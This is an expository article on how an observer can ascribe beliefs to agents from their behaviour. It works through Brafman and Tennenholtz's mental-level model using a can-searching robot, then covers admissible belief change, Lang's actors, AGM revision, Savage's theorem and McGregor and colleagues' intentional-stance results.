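No route is best in every column, so the robot's choice depends on which columns it takes into account. If it treats only A and B as plausible, the worst result is 15 on the left route, 13 on the middle route and 8 on the right, so a maximin robot goes left. If it also treats C as plausible, the worst result on the left route drops to 8 while the middle route's stays at 13, so it takes the middle route.

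The observer can repeat this calculation for all seven candidate sets:

| Worlds treated as plausible | Worst result, left | Worst result, middle | Worst result, right | Maximin choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| {A} | 19 | 13 | 8 | Left |
| {B} | 15 | 20 | 15 | Middle |
| {C} | 8 | 13 | 19 | Right |
| {A, B} | 15 | 13 | 8 | Left |
| {A, C} | 8 | 13 | 8 | Middle |
| {B, C} | 8 | 13 | 15 | Right |
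| {A, B, C} | 8 | 13 | 8 | Middle |

A robot's designer would start with the beliefs in this table and look up the route. An observer who sees the robot take the left route works backwards, so she looks for the rows that end in "Left" and finds {A} and {A, B}.

This settles the earlier disagreement between two observers, one of whom ascribed "A or B" to the robot and the other "B or C". If the robot had believed "B or C", it would have gone right, so the second observer is mistaken, provided that both accept the utilities and the decision criterion. The calculation links the robot's beliefs to its observable actions, as Brafman and Tennenholtz asked for when they posed the grounding question, just as multiplying mass by velocity links momentum to measurable quantities.

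It also fills a gap in Moses and Shoham's account, which defined belief relative to an assumption but did not determine which assumption the robot was making. Here, the plausible worlds are those in which the assumption holds, and the observer identifies them from the robot's route.

### The most general belief assignment

Two sets of plausible worlds, {A} and {A, B}, still explain equally well why the robot chose the left route out of the three. If the set is {A}, the robot believes the can is at A and plans to try B next only as a precaution. If the set is {A, B}, it considers both positions plausible.

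Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm for constructing beliefs returns what they call the *most general belief assignment*, which intuitively makes the fewest assumptions. In the example, this is {A, B}. A robot with {A, B} believes only that the can is not at C, while a robot with {A} also believes that the can is not at B. The larger set therefore represents fewer beliefs, so choosing it fits McCarthy's preference for schemes that ascribe fewer beliefs when they explain the behaviour equally well.

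Under maximin, if any set of plausible worlds fits at a local state, there is a single largest set that fits. Suppose the left route is best for each of two sets of plausible worlds. If the observer combines them, each route's worst result in the combined set is the lower of its worst results in the two sets. The left route's worst result was at least as good as every rival's in each set, so it is still at least as good in the combined one. The observer can therefore keep combining sets that fit until one contains all the others.

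With these illustrative numbers, however, an observer who assumes the principle of indifference has no single most general set to ascribe. The principle gives the same choices as maximin for {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. But for {A, C}, the left and right routes tie for best with an average of 13.5, against 13 for the middle route. The left route therefore fits both {A, B} and {A, C}, and neither set contains the other. Their union, {A, B, C}, does not fit, because there the middle route averages about 15.3 and the left route only 14.

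For the middle route under maximin, the most general set is {A, B, C}. These are all the possibilities the robot's information leaves open, so the observer has no reason to ascribe any belief about the can beyond what the robot knows. The robot may have private reasons to favour B, since {B} also fits the middle route, but its choice of route does not show this.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's own version of the example also rules out {A}. They observe that a robot would head straight for a position if it treated only that one as plausible. Their robot veers left but doesn't drive directly at A, so it must be taking B into account.

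The difference comes from the routes available. Suppose the observer adds a fourth route, which passes between A and B and lets the robot see both before it commits to either. This route scores 18 if the can is at A, 17 if it is at B and 8 if it is at C (these numbers are also illustrative). A robot that treats only A as plausible still prefers the left route, which scores 19. A robot that treats both A and B as plausible prefers the new route, because its worst score is 17, compared with 15 for the left route. Taking the new route therefore fits only {A, B}, and taking the left route fits only {A}. The beliefs an observer ascribes thus depend partly on what else the robot could have done, which in this model is given by its set of possible actions.

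### How the robot can be wrong

Suppose the can is at C and the robot takes the left route. It searches A and B, finds nothing, and reaches the can after 22 metres, for a utility of 8. The right route would have scored 19. The observer can still ascribe the false belief {A, B} to the robot, because the agency hypothesis compares the routes only in the worlds the robot treats as plausible, and the left route was best in those worlds.

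Unlike PW(*l*), B(*l*) may leave out the actual world, so something that holds in all the plausible worlds, such as "the can is not at C", may be false.

The same approach works for a faulty sensor. Suppose the robot's position sensor occasionally reads "B" when the robot is at A. The robot can stop to check its position against a landmark, and acting on a misreading would be worse than the short delay. Under maximin, the robot would stop to check if it treated a misreading as plausible. If it drives on, the observer can ascribe to it the belief that the reading is correct, which is false whenever the sensor has misread.

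After the robot searches A and B without success, its information rules out every world it had treated as plausible. The definition then requires a new, non-empty set of plausible worlds, which in this example can only be {C}. In more complex cases, several new sets may be possible. *Towards Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies how an observer should model such changes.

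Some poor results cannot be explained by false beliefs. Suppose the robot always drove ten metres away from all three positions before taking the left route. Wherever the can was, this would score at least 20 points less than taking the left route directly, so no set of plausible worlds would make it the best choice. The observer would have to reconsider the utilities, the criterion or whether the robot has beliefs of this kind. Brafman and Tennenholtz addressed the last possibility by characterising a class of "goal-seeking" agents that their model fits.

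### What the observer has to know already

Four inputs are a lot for an outside observer to supply, and Brafman and Tennenholtz accept this. They regard beliefs, utilities, decision criterion and behaviour as parts of a "rational balance", and an observer can work out the missing part only with information about the others.

The context is easy to take for granted. Suppose a damaged wheel makes the robot drift left when it tries to drive straight ahead. An observer who doesn't know about the wheel will see the robot go left and ascribe {A, B} to it. But the robot selected "straight ahead", which might fit {A, B, C} if its program doesn't allow for the fault. The observer needs to know what each action does to infer the robot's choice from its path, and she may also need to know whether the program allows for the fault to interpret that choice correctly.

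She also needs to know what the robot's sensors register. If the robot could recognise a can from twenty metres, it might have seen the can at A before it set off. If it had, PW(*l*) would contain only worlds with the can at A, and an observer who ascribed "A or B" would have missed something the robot knew.

The protocol is harder to observe than a path because it covers every local state, including states that the robot never enters on a particular day. An observer who has watched only the first five metres of the left route does not know what the robot would do if A turned out to be empty. It might go on to B, as the table assumes, or it might stop at A and wait forever. If never finding the can counts as worse than finding it by any route, the protocol that stops at A would be a bad choice for a robot that treated B as plausible, so it would fit {A} and not {A, B}. To tell which protocol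 the robot is following, the observer would have to watch more searches, read the program, or assume that the robot will continue in a sensible way.

The observer may be able to infer the utilities from the task. An observer who knows that the robot's job is to fetch the can quickly has good reason to assign higher utility to shorter searches. Maximin requires less information about utilities because it depends only on the order of the outcomes, so any utility function that ranks shorter searches above longer ones would lead to the same choices in the table. The principle of indifference takes averages, so it also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Under either criterion, an observer who is wrong about what the robot wants may ascribe the wrong beliefs to it.

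The decision criterion is perhaps the least visible of the four. Suppose the robot is an optimist that picks the route with the best possible result. If it treated A and B as plausible, it would take the middle route for the chance of scoring 20, because the left route offers at most 19. So if it drives left, it may be treating only A as plausible, or A and C, for which the left and right routes tie at 19. An observer who wrongly assumes maximin will see it drive left and conclude that it treats B as plausible, although it must be disregarding B.

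## How ascribed beliefs change and predict the next action

An observer who knows the robot's goal and decision criterion, and has correctly inferred that it treats A and B as plausible, still cannot predict its next movement. A belief assignment gives a separate set of plausible worlds for each local state, and one metre further on, a new position reading puts the robot in a new local state. Under the definition of belief, the robot could treat {A, B} as plausible before that metre and {B, C} after it, in which case it would turn round without having learned anything about the can.

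Prediction gets no easier once the robot learns something. If it comes close enough to A to see that the can is not there, its information leaves B and C possible, so the observer could ascribe {B}, {C} or {B, C}. A robot with {B} would go on to B, but a robot with {C} might drive past B. Beliefs that explain the first part of the journey therefore imply nothing about the rest. Brafman and Tennenholtz concluded that an observer can predict very little unless she has a way to construct the agent's new beliefs from its old beliefs and its latest observation.

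### Three steps to a prediction

At a symposium in Palo Alto in March 1995, Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed the following procedure:

1. Ascribe beliefs to the agent on the basis of its actions so far.
2. Revise those beliefs, if necessary, to fit what the agent observed after its last action.
3. Work out which action is best under the revised beliefs, and predict that the agent will take it.

In their example, the robot veers left and the observer ascribes {A, B} to it. She predicts that it will continue in the same direction until it can see whether the can is at either position. If it then sees the can at B, she changes the ascribed beliefs to {B} and predicts that it will turn right, towards B.

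The revision step requires the observer to know what the robot has seen. If she does not know where the can is, she can still predict, for example, that the robot will turn towards B if it sees the can there.

### Admissible belief change

Brafman and Tennenholtz suggested a simple rule for the revision step. The agent keeps every plausible world that is consistent with its new information, and chooses a new set of plausible worlds only if none is consistent. They called a belief assignment that follows this rule *admissible*.

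Suppose the agent acts in local state *l* and arrives in local state *l*′. The worlds themselves have changed in the meantime, since a world includes the robot's position. Let N(B(*l*)) be the set of worlds that the plausible worlds turn into when the agent takes the action its protocol prescribes. The rule is then

B(*l*′) = N(B(*l*)) ∩ PW(*l*′),

as long as the right-hand side contains at least one world. If it contains none, *l*′ is a *revision state*, and the agent may treat any non-empty set of the worlds that remain possible as plausible.

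A robot that starts with {A, B} and drives a metre without seeing anything new still has {A, B}. Seeing the can at B leaves {B}. Seeing that A is empty also leaves {B}, because C was not plausible before and the rule does not add it. If the robot then finds B empty too, it has ruled out both of the worlds it found plausible, and only {C} remains.

If there were a fourth position, D, the same surprise would leave both C and D possible, and the rule would allow {C}, {D} or {C, D}. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot is 7 metres from C and 10 from D, and that C and D are 4 metres apart. If it goes to C first, it drives 7 metres if the can is there and 11 if the can is at D. If it goes to D first, it drives 10 metres if the can is there and 14 if the can is at C. A maximin robot therefore goes to C first if its belief is {C} or {C, D}, and to D first if its belief is {D}. The observer cannot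 predict which it will choose until it moves. If it heads for C, she can ascribe {C, D}, the most general set that fits, and start predicting again.

When beliefs are represented as sentences, an admissible change adds the new information to the existing beliefs whenever the two are consistent. This resembles conditioning in probability theory, which drops the possibilities that a new fact excludes and rescales the probabilities of the others, except that here there are no probabilities to rescale. Probabilistic models of other agents' beliefs need a similar link over time, and the model in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) includes a term that makes each belief depend on the previous one.

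### A ranking of possible worlds

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that a belief assignment is admissible exactly when some ranking of the possible initial worlds, with ties allowed, produces it. This ranking stays the same as the agent makes new observations. In each local state, the agent treats as plausible those worlds that it cannot rule out and that began in one of the best-ranked initial worlds still available.

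For the robot with three positions, A and B share first place and C comes second. As long as A or B remains possible, the robot disregards C. Once both are ruled out, C is the best-ranked position left. With four positions, C might rank above D, below it or level with it, corresponding to the sets {C}, {D} and {C, D} respectively. The rule doesn't determine how the robot ranks C and D, and an observer gets no evidence about this ranking from a search in which the can is at A or B.

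This theorem assumes *perfect recall*, meaning the agent's local state contains all its earlier local states. Once such an agent rules out a world, it never has to consider that world again.

### Why admissibility is "almost free"

A tidy representation is no reason to think real machines change their beliefs this way. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to show that an observer may ascribe admissible beliefs to an agent under weak assumptions about its behaviour. They assumed perfect recall, a finite number of local states, runs that end, and a decision criterion that satisfies the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if an agent prefers one action to another when the plausible worlds are {A}, and also when they are {B}, it must prefer that action when they are {A, B}.

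Under some decision criteria, an agent can prefer one action when only the worlds in one set are plausible, prefer it again when only those in a second set are, and yet prefer another action when all of them are. Suppose an agent rates a route by the midpoint between its best and worst scores. In the first two worlds, one route scores 6 each time and another scores 10 and 1, so the agent prefers the first route by 6 to 5.5 if only these worlds are plausible. In two further worlds, the first route scores 3 each time and the second scores 5 and 0, so the agent again prefers the first, by 3 to 2.5, if only those worlds are plausible. But if all four worlds are plausible, the midpoints are 4.5 and 5, and the agent prefers the second route.

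In their central result, Brafman and Tennenholtz claim that if an agent's observed protocol allows an observer to ascribe beliefs to it at the start and at any later revision states, the observer can ascribe admissible beliefs to it in every local state. They therefore call admissibility "almost free".

A zigzagging robot shows why the result is plausible. It drives three metres left, sees nothing, then turns and takes the right route. To explain each movement separately, the observer might say that the robot's beliefs changed from {A, B} to {B, C} for no reason, which is inadmissible. But wherever the can is, the robot's whole protocol involves more driving than the right route, so no beliefs fit the protocol at the start and the robot already fails the theorem's condition.

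An agent may also plan by *backwards induction*, first working out its best last move in each situation it might reach, then its best move just before that, and so on back to the beginning. If the agent satisfies the sure-thing principle, an observer can model it as acting on admissible beliefs even if its actual beliefs change in some other way.

Another theorem makes ascription easier to calculate. So far, the observer has assigned utilities to whole futures, and so has to compare entire protocols. A robot with four possible actions in each of ten local states has 4¹⁰ protocols, or just over a million. Under the same conditions as the central result, the observer can instead assign a utility to each state, chosen so that the agent always takes the action with the best immediate outcome.

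The symposium paper omits the proofs for lack of space, and its central result, as stated, raises a problem about ties. Suppose a robot takes the left route but drives four metres more than it needs to whenever it sees the can at A. It scores 15 whether the can is at A or B. The best worst-case score for {A, B} among the three routes in the earlier table is also 15, so a maximin observer can ascribe {A, B} to the robot at the start. After the robot sees the can at A, its only possible belief is {A}, under which the detour is worse than driving straight there. The observer can therefore no longer ascribe a belief that fits the robot's actions, even though A was plausible from the start.

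Maximin satisfies the sure-thing principle if "prefers" means "finds at least as good". The theorem seems to need the stronger property that improving an option in some plausible worlds, without making it worse in the others, always makes it better overall. Averages have this property, but under maximin an improvement that leaves the worst result unchanged makes no difference.

Even where the theorem holds, the observer's predictions can fail. Suppose the robot drives straight to A, finds it empty, and continues past B to C. An observer who had ascribed {A, B} would have predicted a stop at B. Afterwards she can still find admissible beliefs that fit, with {A} at the start and {C} after the surprise. The theorem applies to the agent's whole protocol, but an observer making predictions has seen only part of it.

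### An algorithm for ascribing the beliefs

When the observer does know the whole protocol, an algorithm can construct the most general admissible belief assignment, if there is one. It relies on a subroutine that finds the most general set of plausible worlds for a single local state, and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Take all the worlds that the agent's information leaves open at the start.
2. Keep the largest subset under which the protocol is a best choice there.
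3. Follow the protocol forward from those worlds, giving each later state the worlds that survive.
4. If the protocol is not a best choice in one of these states, remove the worlds that cause the trouble and return to step 2. If no worlds remain, there is no admissible belief assignment.
5. Otherwise, accept these beliefs and repeat the procedure for any revision states that remain.

For the robot on the left route, the algorithm starts with {A, B, C} and reduces it to {A, B}. It assigns {A} to the state in which the robot has seen the can at A, and {B} to the states in which A is empty and B might still hold the can. Heading for the remaining plausible position is a best choice in each of these states, so the algorithm accepts the assignment. It then restarts from the state in which A and B are both empty, and assigns {C}.

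For the robot that makes the detour, the algorithm gets as far as step 4. The detour is not a best choice when the can is at A, so the algorithm removes A, which leaves {B}. The left route is not a best choice for {B} either, because it scores 15 there and the middle route scores 20. The algorithm therefore finds no admissible beliefs for this robot.

Brafman and Tennenholtz give the algorithm's running time as O(*i*²·*m*·*c*), meaning it grows no faster than a constant multiple of *i*²·*m*·*c*. Here *i* is the number of possible initial worlds, *m* is the number of local states the agent can encounter while following its protocol, and *c* is the time the subroutine takes for one local state. Checking the later states takes up to *m* runs of the subroutine. Each return to step 2 removes at least one initial world, so the algorithm makes at most *i* passes from any one starting point. It has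 at most *i* starting points because every surprise also removes at least one initial world. With three initial worlds and ten local states, the bound is proportional to 90*c*.

This is modest, but *c* may be large. The most obvious way to find the best set for one state is to test every candidate. There are 7 candidates for three positions, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten, and each test requires comparing the protocol with its rivals. The bound shows only that making the beliefs fit together over time adds relatively little to the computation needed to find them at a single moment.

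### Lang's goal-seeking actors

In *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions* (ICAPS 2004), Jérôme Lang also assumed that an agent normally follows a plan that is best by its own preferences. He thought Brafman and Tennenholtz's model was very general, and he studied a narrower case in more detail. His agent, the "actor", has a goal that it either reaches or does not reach. It chooses a successful plan to which it prefers no other. The observer may be unsure of the actor's goal as well as its beliefs and next action.

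Lang examined what an observer should predict after an actor seems to make a mistake. In his example, the actor moves between points on a small map that it knows completely, and the observer knows its destination. The actor could get there in two steps, but it first moves to a point from which the quickest route goes back through the starting point.

If the observer considers all the plans that were available at the start, she finds that no shortest plan begins with that step. She concludes that the actor is not as rational as she assumed, and predicts nothing. If she considers only plans that begin with the step the actor has already taken, the best of them goes back, so she predicts that the actor will turn round. According to Lang, predicting nothing makes sense if the actor settles on a plan before it moves and never reconsiders, while predicting a return makes sense if it can notice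 its mistake on the way. He suggested comparing all the original plans first and, if that yields no prediction, considering only the plans that continue from the actor's present position.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer could look for a false belief that made the strange step sensible. Lang's observer cannot do this, because this actor knows the map. She can only assume less about its rationality, for example that it avoids useless steps but does not always find the shortest plan. This weaker assumption fits more of the actor's behaviour, but it also allows more possible next steps.

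Lang then considered actors with incomplete knowledge, which can perform tests to learn more. Suppose there are two lamps, X and Y, and the actor wants X to be on. It can flip either lamp's switch, and it can test whether Y is on or whether both are on, but it cannot test X alone. The observer sees it flip Y's switch. The actor does not care about Y, but if Y was off, flipping the switch turns it on, and testing whether both lamps are on will then reveal whether X is on. Lang calculated that the actor must initially have believed either that Y was off or that exactly one lamp was on. In both cases, the observer should expect the actor to test whether both are on.

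For simplicity, Lang assumed that an actor's beliefs may be incomplete but are never false. The actual world is then always among the plausible ones, so at least one plausible world remains after every observation and there are no revision states. His model could not describe a robot that disregards C when the can is there, a case the admissibility rule covers with a separate clause for the robot's surprise.

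### Describing a change of belief and recommending one

When the robot finds A and B empty, an engineer might ask what it should believe next. Most work on belief change addresses questions of this kind. In 1985, the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published conditions for rational belief change, now known as the AGM postulates, and other researchers have designed methods that satisfy them. Nittka (2017), in *A Method for Reasoning about other Agents' Beliefs from Observations*, calls this approach the first-person perspective. The third-person perspective, which has received much less attention, concerns what another agent actually believes as it receives new information.

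Brafman and Tennenholtz modelled changes in an agent from a third-person perspective, whatever the agent's own method of updating. The observer only has to think that admissible change describes the agent well enough to predict its behaviour, not that such change is wise.

Booth and Nittka (2008), in *Reconstructing an Agent’s Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*, worked on the same problem with different evidence. Their observer knows which statements an agent has received, and some of what the agent did and did not believe after each one. In a dialogue with a machine, for example, a person who asks "Is the can at B?" presumably does not know whether it is. From such evidence, the observer tries to infer what the agent believed before the dialogue began and what it will believe after the next statement.

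The observer has to assume how the agent revises its beliefs. Booth and Nittka's agent has a core belief that it never gives up and a list of everything it has been told. It starts with the core belief, then goes through the list from the most recent statement to the oldest. It accepts each statement that is consistent with what it has accepted so far and skips the others. If it hears that the can is at A and later that A is empty, it believes that A is empty, unless that conflicts with its core belief. The observer looks for an initial state that explains the evidence while ascribing no more beliefs than necessary, much as Brafman and Tennenholtz look for the most general belief assignment.

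The two perspectives can lead to the same mathematical structure. Booth and Nittka rely on the established result that any revision method satisfying the AGM postulates works like a set of nested spheres of possible worlds. The agent believes whatever is true in every world of the innermost sphere. If new information rules out all of those worlds, the agent moves outwards to the first sphere that contains a world consistent with that information. A ranking of worlds by plausibility has the same structure, with the most plausible worlds in the centre.

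Evidence can count against a theory of how people change their beliefs without counting against a theory of how they should. In Booth and Nittka's framework, an agent that hears a statement must afterwards believe either the statement or its negation. If a person hears that the can is at A and remains undecided, no initial state explains this, and the observer has to find another model of that person. Someone who holds that people ought to make up their minds on hearing such a statement could keep that view and conclude that this person had failed to do so.

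## Whether any behaviour at all can be given beliefs

Booth and Nittka's observer could not assign beliefs to a person who heard a statement and stayed undecided. It would be more worrying if an observer could always assign beliefs. No belief about the can would explain why a robot circles its starting point forever, but an observer could decide that the robot wants to complete as many laps as possible, which would make its behaviour perfectly rational. If she may do the same for every machine, then "this machine acts on its beliefs" is true of all of them and gives no information about any particular one.

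Whether ascription is empty in this way depends on what the observer may choose. If she can choose the robot's goals, its beliefs and the world it takes itself to be in, she can explain any behaviour. The more of these she has to settle beforehand, the more behaviour she will fail to explain.

### Savage's conditions on choice

A *representation theorem* proves that if choices meet certain conditions, an observer can describe them as following from beliefs and preferences of a certain form. Choices that break the conditions cannot be described this way. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known example in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996) took it as the model for their work in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*.

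Savage considered a person choosing between acts, where an act determines what outcome she gets in each possible state of the world. If her preferences meet his conditions, there are probabilities *p* for the states and utilities *u* for the outcomes such that she always prefers the act *a* with the higher expected utility,

Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*(*s*)),

where *a*(*s*) is the outcome of *a* in state *s* and the sum covers all the states. The probabilities represent her beliefs. His main conditions are:

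- She can compare any two acts, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some of the states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers. This is the sure-thing principle in Savage's form.
- Her ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the state in which she receives them.
- If she would rather bet on one event than on another, she would still do so if the prize were different.

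The remaining conditions are more technical. One requires a set of states rich enough for the agent to divide into parts that are each too improbable to affect a given preference.

A robot could fail these conditions. If it would choose the left route over the middle one, the middle over the right, and the right over the left, no probabilities and utilities fit its choices, because the left route would need a higher expected utility than itself.

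But an observer would struggle to check most of the conditions. Savage's acts include every combination of outcomes, such as the result of the left route if the can is at A and the result of the right route if it is at C. A robot that doesn't know where the can is cannot carry out this act, so nobody can watch the robot accept or refuse it. Brafman and Tennenholtz noted that an agent physically chooses an action, such as a signal to its motors, and not an outcome. They therefore looked for conditions on the actions an agent can take, and let utility depend on both the action and the world.

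### Axioms for a cautious agent

Brafman and Tennenholtz consider an agent that makes a single choice. Its information leaves some set of worlds possible, and its policy ranks all its actions for every such set, so the policy also specifies what the agent would do if its favourite action were unavailable. They proved that maximin, with some choice of utilities, could produce such a policy exactly when the policy meets two conditions.

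The more important condition is *closure under unions*. If the agent prefers one action to another when the worlds in a set V are open, and also when the worlds in a set W are open, it must prefer that action when all the worlds in V and W are open.

One of their examples is a policy for wearing a sweater. The agent wears it if it knows that the weather is cold, or that it is either cold or mild, and in no other case. This policy is closed under unions. For instance, the agent leaves the sweater off when the weather is mild, and when it is either cold or hot, so it also leaves it off when it has no information. Under maximin, the following utilities (which are illustrative) produce the policy:

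| Action | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wear the sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Leave it off | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Closure under unions can also lead to strange choices. Alex likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. He would eat an unmarked bar if he knew it was Swiss or American, and also if he knew it was Swiss or French, so closure requires him to eat it if it could be any of the three. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, extend the list to six countries. Alex still eats the bar, because the worst outcome for him is passing up a Swiss one.

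The version of the sure-thing principle that they compare with this condition makes the same demand only when V and W have no worlds in common. An agent that goes by averages satisfies this weaker principle but can break the stronger condition. The averaging robot could take the left route for {A, B} or {A, C} but not for {A, B, C} because position A, where the left route does best, counts once in each of the smaller sets but only once in the larger set that combines them.

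Their other condition resembles transitivity. Suppose that someone prefers skiing to walking when it snows and walking to skiing when it rains, and that she walks when it could be snowing or raining. She apparently dislikes skiing in rain more than walking in snow. If similar choices show that she dislikes jogging in warm weather even more than skiing in rain, she must also dislike it more than walking in snow. So if she prefers walking to jogging when it is warm and jogging to walking when it snows, she must walk when it could be warm or snowing.

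*On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) showed that the same two conditions characterise two further decision criteria. Under *minimax regret*, the agent compares each action's score in each world with the best score possible there, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the can might be at A or B, the left route falls short of the best score by at most 5 (at B), and the middle route by at most 6 (at A), so the robot goes left. *Competitive ratio* divides the best score by the actual one instead of subtracting. Computer scientists use it to judge programs that must act before they have received all their input.

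Any policy that fits one of these three criteria also fits the other two, with different utilities. An observer therefore cannot tell from the policy alone which criterion the agent uses, but she can find that none of them fits. With two actions and three worlds, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and only 26 are closed under unions. With four worlds, only 150 of 32,768 are, or fewer than one in 200. Describing an agent as a maximin chooser therefore rules out most policies, even when the observer may pick any utilities.

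But she can't fully test this description without knowing what the agent would do in every state of information, and she sees only a few of these choices in a single journey.

### Beliefs for an agent with a known goal

These results concern utilities more than beliefs, since the agent takes into account every world it cannot rule out. Brafman and Tennenholtz found that letting the agent also rank worlds by plausibility and disregard the implausible ones does not enlarge the class of policies, as long as the observer is free to choose the utilities.

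Suppose the can-seeking robot goes left because it disregards C. The observer can explain the same choice without this belief by saying that the robot doesn't mind what happens if the can is at C. To do this, the observer adds 100 to every route's score at C. The worst result on each route then comes from A or B whenever either is possible, so a maximin robot ignores C without believing anything about it. If the robot learns that the can is at C, it still takes the right route, because adding the same amount to every route leaves that one with the highest score there.

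Ascribed beliefs therefore make a separate contribution to explaining behaviour only if the observer fixes the utilities first. In 1994, Brafman and Tennenholtz characterised the class of "goal-seeking" agents and presented this as a step towards answering the adequacy question of when to treat a thing as having beliefs. Their representation theorem covered only utilities of 0 and 1, so each outcome was either good or bad. In 1997, they extended it to any utilities, provided that no two were equal.

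The 1997 theorem starts from choices that a pure maximin agent would not make. Suppose the robot knows that the can is at A or C. On the left route its worst score is 8, and on the middle route it is 13, so maximin favours the middle route. If the robot prefers the left route anyway, it must be treating A as more plausible than C. The observer collects all such comparisons, and can ascribe beliefs to the agent exactly when two conditions hold:

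- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- Suppose the agent prefers one action to another in some state of information. Take the most plausible worlds in that state, and among them the world where the rejected action does worst. The agent must keep the same preference when only this world and any one of the others are open.

Some robots' preferences don't fit any belief. Suppose that a robot knows the can is at A or C and likes the left route best, then the right route, then the middle one. Its preference for left over middle implies that A is more plausible than C, but its preference for right over middle implies the reverse. If it treated only A or only C as plausible, it would rank the middle route second, and if it treated both as plausible, it would rank the middle route first. It ranks the middle route last, so none of these beliefs fits.

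An optimist that judges each route only by its best possible score would prefer both outer routes to the middle one if it treated A and C as plausible. The observer can therefore still ascribe beliefs to the agent by changing the decision criterion, just as she could for the circling robot by changing its goal. The conditions limit which behaviour can be given beliefs only if she keeps the goal and the decision criterion fixed.

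### Imagined environments

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) studied what happens when the observer may choose both the goal and the beliefs. Their observer, "the theorist", knows what a system would do after any series of sensor readings, or how likely it would be to take each action, but knows nothing about its insides. She asks whether its behaviour would be the best way to achieve some goal in some environment.

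They call such an environment, together with its goal, a *teleo-environment*. At each step the environment receives the system's action and produces a sensor reading and a signal of either "success" or "no success". The system gets the sensor reading but not the signal. Its behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour would give it a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

For the can-seeking robot, a teleo-environment might be a room where the can is equally likely to be at A or B, with success defined as reaching the can before the battery runs out. The definition treats the room and the success signal as a single object, but the room represents what the robot believes and the signal what it wants. The room the robot believes it is in can be quite different from the actual one.

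With this much freedom, the theorist can always find an interpretation. She can imagine an environment where the system never succeeds, whatever it does. Every behaviour is then optimal, because none does better than any other. This interpretation is trivial because it fits every system.

She might therefore ask for a teleo-environment in which the system's actual behaviour is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues proved that one exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action.

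Random behaviour cannot be uniquely optimal. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between going left and right, its chance of success is the average of the chances for the two routes. If this average is the highest possible, each route must have that same chance by itself, so the coin toss isn't the only best choice.

If a system's behaviour is deterministic, the theorist can construct the environment she needs. She lists what the system does in every situation and imagines a world where any departure from the list makes success permanently impossible.

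Suppose that each step the circling robot takes along its circle has a 1/2 chance of success, independent of earlier steps, and that any other movement rules out later success. A robot that keeps circling is then certain to succeed eventually, while one that leaves the circle after three steps has only a 7/8 chance. If every sensor reading is possible in this imagined world, any departure from the robot's actual behaviour lowers its chance of success, so only that behaviour is optimal. The theorist can then say that the robot circles because it "believes" that doing anything else would end its chance of success.

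An observer can also say that a clock "believes" all is lost unless it moves its hands exactly as it does. But an animal that sometimes chooses at random has no teleo-environment that singles out its behaviour. This distinction between deterministic and random systems is sharp, but hardly anyone would use it to separate things with beliefs from things without them. McGregor and colleagues therefore call their theorem a "no-go theorem" for the hope that agents' behaviour has some special feature that an observer could test for.

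### Updating on not having succeeded

Requiring the ascribed beliefs to change sensibly as the system learns would add little restriction, much as admissibility added little in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model. McGregor and colleagues proved that if a behaviour is optimal for one teleo-environment, then after any possible series of actions and sensor readings, the rest of the behaviour is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment.

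The update is a modified form of Bayesian conditioning. In one example, an agent enters environment X if it succeeds on the first step, which happens with probability 0.9, and environment Y if it doesn't. The agent's sensors cannot distinguish X from Y, but success on the next step requires a different action in each.

An agent that conditioned only on its sensor readings would still consider X nine times as likely as Y, and would take the action suited to X. But in X it has already succeeded, and a second success adds nothing. Taking the action suited to X leaves its chance of at least one success at 0.9, while taking the action suited to Y raises it to 1 if that action always works in Y. An optimal agent therefore acts as though it is in Y.

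So the theorist updates the ascribed beliefs on the actions, the sensor readings and the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded, even though the agent cannot observe success and may already have achieved it. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating *value-laden filtering*. To use ordinary Bayesian updating instead, the theorist can always modify the teleo-environment so that success happens at most once.

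Requiring orderly updates therefore does not rule out any behaviour. After any number of laps, the circling robot can still be given the belief that it has not yet succeeded and must keep circling.

### Usefulness and the thermostat

Dennett considered a similar trick in *True Believers*. An observer could treat a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and as wanting above all to stay there. Staying still would then be rational. Dennett objected that this doesn't help the observer predict what the lectern will do, because she already knew it would stay still and chose its beliefs to fit.

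This objection also applies to the circling robot. To write down a world that punishes every departure from the robot's behaviour, the theorist needs a full list of that behaviour, so she cannot use the "belief" to predict a step that is not on her list. But an observer who ascribes {A, B} to the can-seeking robot after watching it for a few metres can predict that it will turn towards B if it sees the can there, although she has never seen it do so.

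McGregor and colleagues largely accept this. They doubt that it would often, if ever, be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does. Dennett's idea is that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and they call this a "crucial missing component" of their framework. The framework identifies which attributions are consistent with behaviour, but not which are better or more natural.

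Thermostats are a harder case. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. An observer can say it wants the room at about 20 degrees and believes the room is now too cold. She can then correctly predict that the heating will come on, and that it will come on again if someone opens a window. But the rule about 19 and 21 degrees gives the same predictions and is just as easy to use.

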